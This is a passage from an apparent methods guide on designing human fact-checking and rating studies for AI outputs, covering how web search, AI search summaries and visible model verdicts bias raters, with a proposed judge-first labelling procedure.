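| 5 | Within 72 hours, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

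In experiment 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

In experiment 5, people installed a browser plug-in that recorded their Google results. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. People whose results were at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched, but those who saw only very reliable sites were not. People chose their own search terms, so this comparison doesn't prove that the unreliable results caused the belief, though that seems the most likely explanation.

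The search terms made a large difference to whether unreliable sites appeared in the results. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the rest. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned at least one unreliable result 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did.

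### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different things. Resnick and colleagues reported correlations, which show whether raters give high and low scores to the same articles as journalists do. If searching raised every rater's trust in every article by one point, the correlations wouldn't change, but belief in false articles would go up.

Something like this seems to have happened in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, where participants generally became more willing to believe true articles as well. The gap between the acceptance of true and false articles widened by 1.5 points in experiment 1 and 4.3 points in experiment 5, and it narrowed by 2 to 5 points in the other three. These small, inconsistent changes suggest that searching made people more trusting without making them much better or worse at telling true from false. That is still a problem for a study that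 counts how many of a model's false claims raters accept.

Another difference is that Resnick and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 54 people, so one person's bad search mattered little, while Aslett and colleagues analysed individual answers. But in Resnick and colleagues' study, even a single rater who searched did better than a single rater who only read, so averaging can't fully explain why the results differ.

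Timing doesn't seem to explain the difference. Resnick and colleagues' raters saw articles weeks or months after publication, when fact-checks had had time to appear, but in Experiment 3 searching had almost the same effect on belief in false articles months later. The choice of articles doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Close to half of Resnick and colleagues' articles came from an earlier project by many of the researchers behind the five experiments, and the results on those articles were similar to those on the rest.

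The task may matter more. Resnick and colleagues' raters had to name the best evidence they found before they gave a score, which is harder to do after a glance at a results page. Requiring a search isn't enough, since experiment 5 required one and had the largest effect on belief in false articles. The search results may also have differed in quality, but this is hard to check because Resnick and colleagues asked only for search terms and the best link. In a smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people judged misleading videos before and after searching, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. So searching doesn't always make people more gullible.

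The fact-checkers often disagreed (κ = 0.42). Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the false articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their vote. The effect had the same direction, but on the true-or-false question it was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

Searching for a model's claim in its own words, such as "The bridge opened in 1932", tends to bring up pages that give the same date. Raters should instead search for the bridge's opening date, without the model's answer in the query, and submit the page that settled the matter for them. It also makes sense to record a label before and after the search. If many labels change from "false" to "true", somebody should review the pages those raters submitted.

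### Web access without AI assistants

To show that a question is hard, test designers have often let people use the web while answering it. The scores from these tests are now mostly of historical interest, but the rules are still useful models for a rating protocol.

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be difficult even with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly after an average of more than 30 minutes with web access, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Experts in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised a mistake. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest subset when the test came out, and later models have improved substantially. The human scores show that raters who lack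 the background may get very little from half an hour on the web, so letting non-experts search isn't enough to make their verdicts on chemistry claims usable as truth labels.

BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of web browsing, asks for short facts that are hard to find but easy to confirm. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes how BrowseComp's question writers made sure that another person couldn't find the answer within ten minutes and that the models of the time couldn't find it either. *LiveBrowseComp* later used BrowseComp questions to screen its own question writers. Each candidate tried ten questions using only web search, had to spend at least two hours before giving up, and needed two right answers to pass.

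The clearest ban on AI comes from a Korean version of the test, *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). It gave 60 questions to four native Korean speakers, with one person and one attempt per question. They could use any conventional search engine and any public web page, but not ChatGPT, language models with web access or other AI assistants. After 30 minutes they had to answer or leave the question blank. They got 9 right and 7 wrong, and ran out of time on the other 44. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 26 of the same questions right. It also scored 84.4% on the original BrowseComp, which included only questions that the models of the time couldn't answer.

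Raters usually check a given claim, which is much easier than finding an answer from scratch. Even so, the 44 blanks show why a protocol with a time limit needs a "could not determine" label. Without it, raters who run out of time have to guess, and the easiest guess is the model's answer. The blanks also suggest that paying once to find good evidence may be a better use of money than paying every rater to search for it.

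*GIM* (2026), by contrast, let people use both the web and AI. Participants had five hours for 20 questions and guaranteed access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and they could paste in a model's answer as a fallback. The researchers asked them what kinds of resources they had used, such as "Google Search" or "Books", but only for the whole batch. That suits a study of what people can do with AI, but the same record would be almost useless in a rating study, because nobody could tell which answers had come from a model. If raters may choose their own sources, they need to report them for each item.

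### AI summaries in search results

The rules in *K-BrowseComp* allow search engines and ban AI assistants, but a search engine may now also give AI-written answers. Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries placed above the ordinary results, became part of default search in the United States in May 2024 (*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, 2026). The participants in Resnick and colleagues' study and in the five experiments by Aslett and colleagues searched between 2019 and 2021, so none of them saw these summaries. A rater who follows the same instructions today may read an AI verdict on the claim without asking for it.

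How often this happens depends on the wording of the search. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 84.3% of those beginning with "how". Longer searches triggered AI Overviews more often, even when they weren't questions. About half of the searches were about sports, so the overall rate may be a poor guide for raters who check factual claims. The rate for science topics was 39.9%.

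This complicates the advice to search with a neutral question. "When did the bridge open?" leaves out the model's answer, but questions like this tend to bring up a summary. A few keywords, such as the bridge's name and "opening date", also leave out the answer and probably bring up a summary less often. Only 12.6% of three-word searches that weren't questions produced one.

The summaries also contain errors. Xu and colleagues split them into 98,020 claims and had an AI system compare each claim with the pages that the summary cited. The cited pages didn't support 11% of the claims. (The system's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 98 of 100 sampled claims.) Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results, so a rater who relies on the summary is again using evidence that a model picked. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu,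 Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. When a summary appeared on the same page as a featured snippet, another kind of highlighted answer, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases, so two raters could run the same search and get different answers depending on which box they read.

A summary also seems to discourage people from looking further. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found, in browsing data from 900 US adults, that people clicked a result on 8% of page visits with an AI Overview and 15% without one. That difference could arise because summaries appear for simpler questions, but a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues also found that the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

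There is evidence that the summaries also change people's attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health topics. Compared with a page with no summary, a summary that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable and one that stressed harms made them less favourable, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle. The study measured opinions rather than factual labels, so the size of the effect on raters is unknown, but some effect seems likely.

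### Blocking and logging the summaries

The most secure way to keep summaries out is for the study to supply the results itself, as with the no-summary page in that experiment. A study can save ordinary results for each item in advance and show raters a copy, or let them search a fixed collection of documents, as *LiveBrowseComp* did with models. All raters then use the same material, and a reviewer can check it later. However, raters can find only what the collection contains, so whoever builds it chooses the evidence.

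If raters need the live web, a browser extension could hide Google's AI summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* describes a method the extension might use to find them. Google often changes the code of its results page, so the researchers looked for the small icon with the label "AI Overview" beside it and worked outwards to the surrounding block. They did this to copy the text, but an extension could use the same method to remove it. Someone would have to test the extension every day or so, since a layout change could bring the summaries back without anyone noticing.

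Logging is less strict but shows what raters did. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a free browser extension that records searches, the ranking of results, clicks, scrolling and the text of AI summaries on Google and Bing, and saves a copy of each results page. It runs only during a session that the researcher starts. In the developers' tests on scripted searches, it captured the summaries correctly. It works in Chrome and related browsers but not in Firefox or Safari, and it doesn't yet log conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also records what people type, although it masks passwords, so raters should be told about it and should stay out of personal accounts.

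Logs can be incomplete. When people who had to search rated false articles in experiment 5, the plug-in captured data for only 73% of their ratings. A log can also show that a summary was on the screen, but not that the rater read it.

The cautious approach is to count every label as AI-assisted if an AI summary appeared during the search. Comparing those labels with the others can suggest whether the summaries had an effect but can't settle it, because the claims that trigger summaries may differ from the ones that don't. If the budget allows, researchers can hide summaries from a random half of the raters on each item. The difference between the two halves then shows how much the summaries changed the labels.

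### Access levels

The table runs roughly from the least access to the most.

| What raters may use | What a label can establish | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that the model picked | Whether the claim follows from those passages | Raters can't see what the model missed or cut |
| Passages that a person or a separate system picked | Whether that evidence backs the claim; truth only if the search was thorough | Every rater inherits the same gaps |
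| The full text of the cited source | Whether the source backs the claim in context | Long reading time, and the model may still have chosen the source |
| Links that other raters found | Whether the claim survives the evidence that several people found | Shared links lead to shared errors, which look like agreement |
| The open web, with AI summaries blocked and AI assistants banned | Whether the claim is true, as far as this rater could tell in the time allowed | Poor results, or pages that repeat the model's mistake |
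| The open web, with AI summaries logged | The same, but only for labels where no summary appeared | Gaps in the log, and fewer usable labels |
| The open web, with no blocking or logging | What a person with ordinary search tools concludes | Nobody can tell which labels an AI influenced |

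## Deciding whether raters see the model's answer

Even if a study blocks every chatbot and AI summary, its rating screen can still show raters a model's opinion. A rater checking a model's claim, such as "The bridge opened in 1931", has to read it, but can check it without seeing a model's verdict on it, such as a pre-ticked "supported". The designer therefore has to decide whether to show the verdict.

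Psychologists call it anchoring when the first answer a person sees pulls their judgment toward it. A suggested verdict can affect a rater's label in several ways, and not all of them are bad.

One reason raters may accept a model's wrong answer is that agreeing usually takes less work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. They had planted errors in some of the figures. Some people only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes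 but only 31% of those that required understanding the task's rules. People who liked AI missed more errors than people who were wary of it. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without them.

A suggestion can also change how evidence looks to a person. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a perpetrator's face with possible matches. They thought a face looked more like the perpetrator's if they had read that facial recognition software gave it a high similarity score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

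Sometimes a model's suggestion points out something the rater overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators missed that an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, but a model identified it. The project now shows annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own, so they can still benefit from the suggestions after labeling independently.

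### Correcting a parser's output

An early demonstration of anchoring in labels came from linguistics. A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, including which other word each word depends on. Researchers often made answer keys for parsers by having people correct a parser's output, which is faster than starting from scratch. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how this practice affects the answer keys.

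Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student labelled every word from scratch and a second corrected those labels. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. None of the students who made corrections knew where the labels had come from. This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows how often each parser got both a word's dependency and its type right, according to each key.

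| Where the answer key started | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers score about the same on the first key, but on each of the other two, the parser that supplied the draft scores 3 to 4 points higher. Each parser also scores better on the key drafted from the other parser's output than on the human one, probably because the parsers made some of the same mistakes and the students left them in. Using a different company's model to draft the labels would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

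These students still showed anchoring, even though they had months of experience and the form required them to approve or correct the labels for each word.

The fifth student hadn't worked on the sentence and ranked the labels wherever the keys differed, without knowing which key each label came from. These judges preferred the key a person had started in 57% to 64% of cases, so the edited labels were somewhat worse as well as less independent. The preference was much stronger when a student had approved a label that only one parser produced (74% to 85%) than when both parsers had produced it (52% to 58%).

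Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people correct a parser's draft only where several parsers agree, and label everything else from scratch. This could save a lot of time with little loss of quality. But it would be a poor way to check a model, because when models make the same mistake, people would see the wrong answer already filled in.

### Suggested tags

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a larger experiment with language models and 410 online workers. In the main part, people tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, choosing from 20 tags such as "Family & Friends" for an influence on someone's health decisions. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag normally counted if at least three chose it.

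One group of raters saw no suggestions. The others saw the tags that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had chosen for the excerpt, either in a line of text headed "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI", or as highlights on the answer options. The table shows the share of GPT-4's tags that the raters also gave, and its ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Raters who had to choose a tag for it to count | No suggestions | GPT-4's tags shown |
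|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the tags came from an AI didn't stop the tags from influencing their labels. Highlighting produced the most unanimous agreement with GPT-4, but even a plain line of text doubled the overlap in the majority vote.

The researchers then used the raters' majority votes as an answer key to score GPT-4. They used F1, a measure that penalises a model both for giving tags that aren't in the key and for missing tags that are:

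F1 = 2 × (tags in both) / (tags the model gave + tags in the key)

Suppose a model gives a tag to 10 excerpts, the key gives it to 8, and 6 excerpts are on both lists. F1 is then 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the answer key came from people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 when it came from people who had seen GPT-4's tags as text, although GPT-4's tags were the same both times. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from raters who had seen Llama's tags. The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher learned from the conversations. Unaided raters gave the tag "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, and raters who saw GPT-4's tags as text gave it to 19.

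GPT-4's suggested tags didn't save time. Raters spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the longer times include an extra question about how helpful the tags were. Raters with suggestions felt more confident but did no better on the questions that checked whether they understood the task.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) got a different result on time. Two people labelling the emotions in short texts took about 50% longer when they couldn't see a model's labels, and agreement fell only slightly. The researchers then went back to showing the labels. A test with two people, who began with 40 texts, is too small to show that the labels were harmless, but the time saving may well be real. It probably depends on the task, so it's worth measuring in a pilot before giving up independence for it.

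The tagging experiment's main limitation is that the task is subjective. Unaided raters often disagreed about which tags applied, so a majority of five is an unreliable standard. Some of the extra tags may have been good ones that people had overlooked in a list of 20. The experiment therefore shows that suggestions changed the labels, but not how many of the changes were mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts might be harder to sway than online workers, though the suggestions still influenced the linguistics students despite their training. Whichever labels were better, an answer key that shifts this far towards a model's suggestions is useless for scoring that model.

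### Support labels at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation tested systems that find passages and write answers citing them. Raters read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, then chose "full support", "partial support" or "no support". This task is close to the one in the bridge example and is less open to interpretation than tagging conversations.

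*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared raters' labels with GPT-4o's. On 22 topics, raters worked from scratch and matched GPT-4o's label on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. On 14 other topics, raters saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, and their final label matched it on 72% of 4,165 pairs. The published counts imply that κ rose from about 0.33 to 0.57.

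Part of the increase in agreement could be because the second set of topics was easier, but there are some signs that this isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4o used the three labels in similar proportions on both sets (46%, 36% and 18% on the first, and 49%, 32% and 19% on the second). Pairs where GPT-4o chose "full support" and the rater chose "no support" were also about equally common, at 5.9% and 6.3%. The drop in disagreement therefore came mostly from closer calls involving "partial support", as you'd expect if raters accepted GPT-4o's label when they were unsure. A cleaner test would have used the same topics and shown the label to a random half of the raters.

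The study also gives a reason for caution about relying on unaided raters. The researchers randomly picked about 15 disagreements between GPT-4o and the rater from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch. On the topics where raters had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the disputed pairs and with the original rater on 31%. On the topics where raters had edited GPT-4o's labels, the figures were 52% and 37%, so this person sided with GPT-4o more often even when the rater had seen its label and deliberately changed it.

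Some of the original raters' mistakes were oversights. They missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and they sometimes chose "full support" when nothing in the passage supported the sentence, possibly because they already believed it. GPT-4o also had weaknesses, such as choosing "partial support" when a passage only shared the sentence's theme.

A sample made up only of disagreements can show which of two parties is more accurate. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those pairs don't give either one an advantage. If the independent person was always right, GPT-4o was ahead by 20 percentage points on the disputed pairs from the first set of topics. These disputes made up 44% of all pairs there, so GPT-4o would be about 9 points more accurate overall. (This is only a rough figure, because the researchers took the same number of disputes from each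 topic regardless of how many it had.)

The sample can't show how accurate GPT-4o or the original raters are, because it leaves out every pair on which they agreed. They could have agreed on a wrong label for 5% of all pairs or for 25%, and the disputed pairs could look the same. These shared errors matter most for independence. Showing raters the model's label probably creates more of them, because a rater who accepts a wrong label turns a disagreement into an agreement. To find these errors, a study also needs to recheck a random sample of the pairs on which the model and the raters agreed.

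The result also depends heavily on the judgment of one independent person, who chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, while the original raters had chosen "no support" for 47% of them. GPT-4o's ratings were also more lenient than the original raters', which may partly explain why this person agreed with it. Another model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o even more, but this is weak evidence because models tend to make the same mistakes.

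If the independent person was right, the TREC raters needed help, but raters who copied GPT-4o's labels would still be useless as a check on GPT-4o. Using more raters per pair and asking them to highlight the supporting words would deal with careless reading without this drawback. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes support labels that came either entirely from people or entirely from a model. For another part of the evaluation, people still edited model-written drafts of the lists of facts that a good answer should contain.

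### Judging before or after the AI's verdict

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal et al., 2024) tested whether it helps to have people judge a case before they see an AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 150 people read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case and was wrong about the last one.

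One group gave their own judgment, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The other group did these steps in the opposite order. The table shows the share of people who were right about the case the AI got wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

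People who judged first did much better until they saw the AI's wrong assessment. After that, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. When people confirmed or changed the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right about all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others. Judging first didn't protect people's final decisions from the AI's errors, so the judgment to keep is the one they made before they saw the AI's assessment.

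Judging before seeing the AI's assessments may make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 35.1% of the people who judged first were right about both of the other cases, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen the AI's correct assessments. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* overstates the result of these experiments when it cites them as evidence that people blindly agree with a machine. Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment adopted the AI's wrong assessment. Another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong but looks like a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. A study that counts only exact copies of the AI's verdict would miss the second group. A "partial support" option offers raters the same kind of compromise. If the only options are "supported"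 and "contradicted", raters' confidence ratings may reveal a similar shift.

### A judge-first procedure

Forensic scientists have a version of this procedure called linear sequential unmasking. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's prints. The method also limits which later changes to the analysis are allowed and requires a record of them. *Biased and Biasing* notes that the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield. Even information the examiner needs, such as the suspect's prints, can distort the analysis if it comes too early.

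Human evaluation of AI can follow much the same order:

1. **Hide the verdict.** The software shouldn't send it to the rater's browser until the rater has submitted a label. Highlights, confidence scores and pre-ticked boxes can give it away, and so can a queue that puts all the claims the model doubted at the end.
2. **Hide which system produced the item.** Replace names with neutral codes and give every item the same formatting, as the researchers did when they compared WikiCrow's statements with Wikipedia's.
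3. **Shuffle human and model items together.** If every claim comes from an AI, raters can bring their general opinion of AI to all of them. The human items should be similar in length and subject, or raters will quickly learn to tell them apart.
4. **Lock the first label.** Raters submit a label, the words in the evidence that support it and how confident they are. They can't go back and edit these.
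5. **Reveal the verdict later, if at all.** It's best to wait until the rater has finished the whole batch. Otherwise, a rater who sees the model's verdict after each item will learn its habits and may start to imitate them.
6. **Record both labels.** If a rater changes a label after the reveal, keep the old one, the new one and the reason for the change.

Suppose a rater skims a passage about a bridge and marks the claim "The bridge opened in 1931" as supported. She then sees that an automatic judge labeled it "contradicted" because the mayor opened the bridge "the following spring", and she changes her label. Her second label is correct and should go into any dataset that needs correct answers, ideally after someone who hasn't seen the judge's label has confirmed it. But the study should score the judge against her first label, because the judge influenced the second. Using the second label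 would raise the judge's score even if the judge had been wrong and had persuaded her anyway.

The procedure doesn't make labelling easier. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes "criteria drift", in which people refine their standards as they see more answers, so labels from the first day may not mean the same as labels from the last. This is a good reason to run a practice batch, settle the rules and have raters redo a few early items at the end. It doesn't justify showing raters a model's verdict, because that would make their standards more consistent mainly by replacing them with the model's.

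When the answer is short, designers can also hide the claim. Raters get the passage and the question "When did the bridge open?", write "1932", and only then see the model's answer, 1931. This keeps the claim from anchoring their answer. The method is harder to use with long answers, but raters could list the facts that a good answer should contain before they read the model's.

### When raters judge the reasoning

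None of this works unchanged if raters have to judge the model's reasoning, because they must read it. But a rater who reads that "bridges usually open the year after workers finish them" before checking the passage may accept the model's date for the same bad reason.

The safest solution is to use separate raters. One group sees the evidence and the claim without the reasoning and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The other group sees the evidence and the reasoning and judges each step. A fluent argument can still mislead the second group into accepting a weak step, but it can't affect the first group's labels. The drawback is the cost of paying two groups to read the same evidence.

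A cheaper option is for one rater to do both jobs in order. She answers the question from the evidence and locks her answer before she sees the model's reasoning. Knowing the evidence well should help her spot bad steps. However, she may be too harsh on reasoning that leads to a different answer from hers and too easy on reasoning that leads to the same one. That would be a serious problem, because flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer, as Pham and colleagues found. Removing the model's final answer and having her label each step before she sees the next should help.

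Separate raters are worth the money if the support labels will be used to score the model. If the study is mainly about the quality of the reasoning, it is probably enough to have raters answer before they see the model's answer. Researchers can also measure how much the reasoning sways raters by showing it for a random half of the items. A study of contradictions in biology papers ran its tasks both with and without the model's reasoning. The same comparison is useful when a study gives raters explanations or critiques, since these may help them catch errors they would otherwise miss.

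## Deciding when AI assistance is worth the loss of independence

The drawback of keeping AI away from raters is that people working alone may do little better than guess on hard items. Suppose a rater labels difficult claims "true" or "false" and gets 55% of them right. Even if her errors are unrelated to the model's, a majority vote would need about 70 similar raters, with errors unrelated to one another's, to reach 80% accuracy.

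The case for AI assistance, meaning any AI output that a rater sees or asks for while judging, is strongest where models already do better than people, as GPT-5.5 did on the Korean browsing test. A study that bans AI on items like those may grade a good model against bad labels. But assistance can also pass on the mistakes that the labels should reveal, so a designer needs to know how much accuracy it adds and how many of the AI's errors raters adopt.

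### Dividing the work between people and AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested two ways of using AI: to label the items where its confidence was high, and to help people with the rest. The items were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence for and against them, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's "confidence" was the share of runs that gave this verdict, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 if all agreed.

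The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also hired 475 people through Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and let them search the web. Individually, these people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six people per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, still below the AI's score. The scoring was a little harsh on people, because it counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

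The AI did much worse when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct labels. In another round, raters also saw the evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdicts. Their vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

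Both figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers picked the 0.62 cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, and they didn't test it on new ones. The round that produced 91.3% was open to people who had taken part before, while the unaided raters behind the 89.3% were new to the task. When the researchers later compared practised raters with and without the evidence, combined accuracy was 90.5% with it and 90.3% without, so much of the apparent two-point gain may have come from practice.

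All these results also depend on the reference labels. Three people from a separate group, trained in fact-checking, labelled each sentence, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but they don't report an error rate, how often the three labellers agreed, or whether the labellers could use AI tools. If some did use them, the AI's 87.7% could be too high. Ordinary labelling mistakes matter too, because a gain of two percentage points is only 38 sentences.

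The combined labels can't serve as a check on the AI, whatever their exact accuracy, because 85% of them are the AI's own verdicts. The published figures imply that about 125 of those verdicts were wrong, roughly three-quarters of the errors left at 91.3% accuracy. The procedure never sends any of these errors to a person. For example, if a popular web page gives the wrong opening date for a bridge and the AI finds that page on every run, the AI's confidence will be high and its error will enter the dataset without human review.

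### Which kinds of help mislead people

To find out what help to give, Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task with different people, about 72 in each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw various combinations of the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Only the search results and quotations, shown without reasoning or a verdict, made raters significantly more accurate on the 280 hard sentences. Raters given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters.

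The other kinds failed largely because of over-reliance, which the researchers define as doing worse than unaided raters on the items the AI gets wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had found the same problem in an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true, that other people had written to be misleading. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, or both. A final group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

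People who read the explanations were 74% accurate and took about a minute per claim, while people who read the passages were 73% accurate and took two and a half minutes. People who saw only the claims were 59% accurate. But the explanations' own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who read them would have done slightly better by copying those verdicts.

The table splits accuracy in both studies by whether the AI's verdict was right. The last column is error consistency, or how closely the raters' errors track the AI's. That column and the 45% are calculations from the published figures.

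| Study | What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | κ on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 0.16 |
| Jain and colleagues | The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 0.43 |
| Si and colleagues | Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 0.09 |
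| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.23 |
| Si and colleagues | Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Si and colleagues | Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.15 |
| Si and colleagues | Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.44 |

Correct explanations helped people, but wrong ones hurt them, and in both studies explanations made people's errors follow the AI's much more closely. Adding the passages didn't solve the problem, because people who had both explanations and passages took longer than people who had only the passages and were still less accurate on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong (43% against 54%, although the groups were small).

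Showing people evidence without a verdict worked best. It made them more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Error consistency still rose a little in both studies, probably in part because people and the AI were working from the same material. Si and colleagues found that both the explanations and the people who read the Wikipedia passages were less accurate when the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence.

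The workers' comments help explain the over-reliance. Many found the explanations convincing, especially explanations that quoted the passages, and others knew nothing about the topic. When workers disagreed with a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation rejected a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then confirmed both details. A better model would contradict itself less often, so raters would have fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

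Showing people AI arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance in both studies, but it also removed most of the benefit of AI assistance. Si and colleagues found that ChatGPT could often write a persuasive case for the wrong side. In the DeepMind study, people were least accurate with the two-sided version of the ten tested, at 64.9%, although the difference from unaided raters wasn't statistically significant. That version also showed them twice as much text as any other, which they may have ignored.

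In the DeepMind study, showing raters the AI's verdict with either a confidence score or its reasoning caused over-reliance, while showing the verdict alone caused no statistically significant over-reliance. This is weak evidence that bare verdicts are safe, since suggested labels with no explanation strongly influenced raters in the tagging experiment. Raters in the DeepMind study over-relied on the AI despite several on-screen warnings that its output could be misleading. A bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance.

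The effects also changed as raters gained experience. In the last round, unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, were right on only 70.0%. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out, but help that looks useful in a pilot with new raters can still make them less accurate later. A long project should repeat the comparison every few months and whenever the AI changes.

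The AI systems in these studies are also old. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a fact-checker built on a current model would probably beat the 87.7% in the DeepMind study. A better fact-checker strengthens the case for assistance, because people would outperform it on fewer items. But its remaining errors would be harder to catch, since raters would have more reason to trust it.

### Whether AI should help write the answer key

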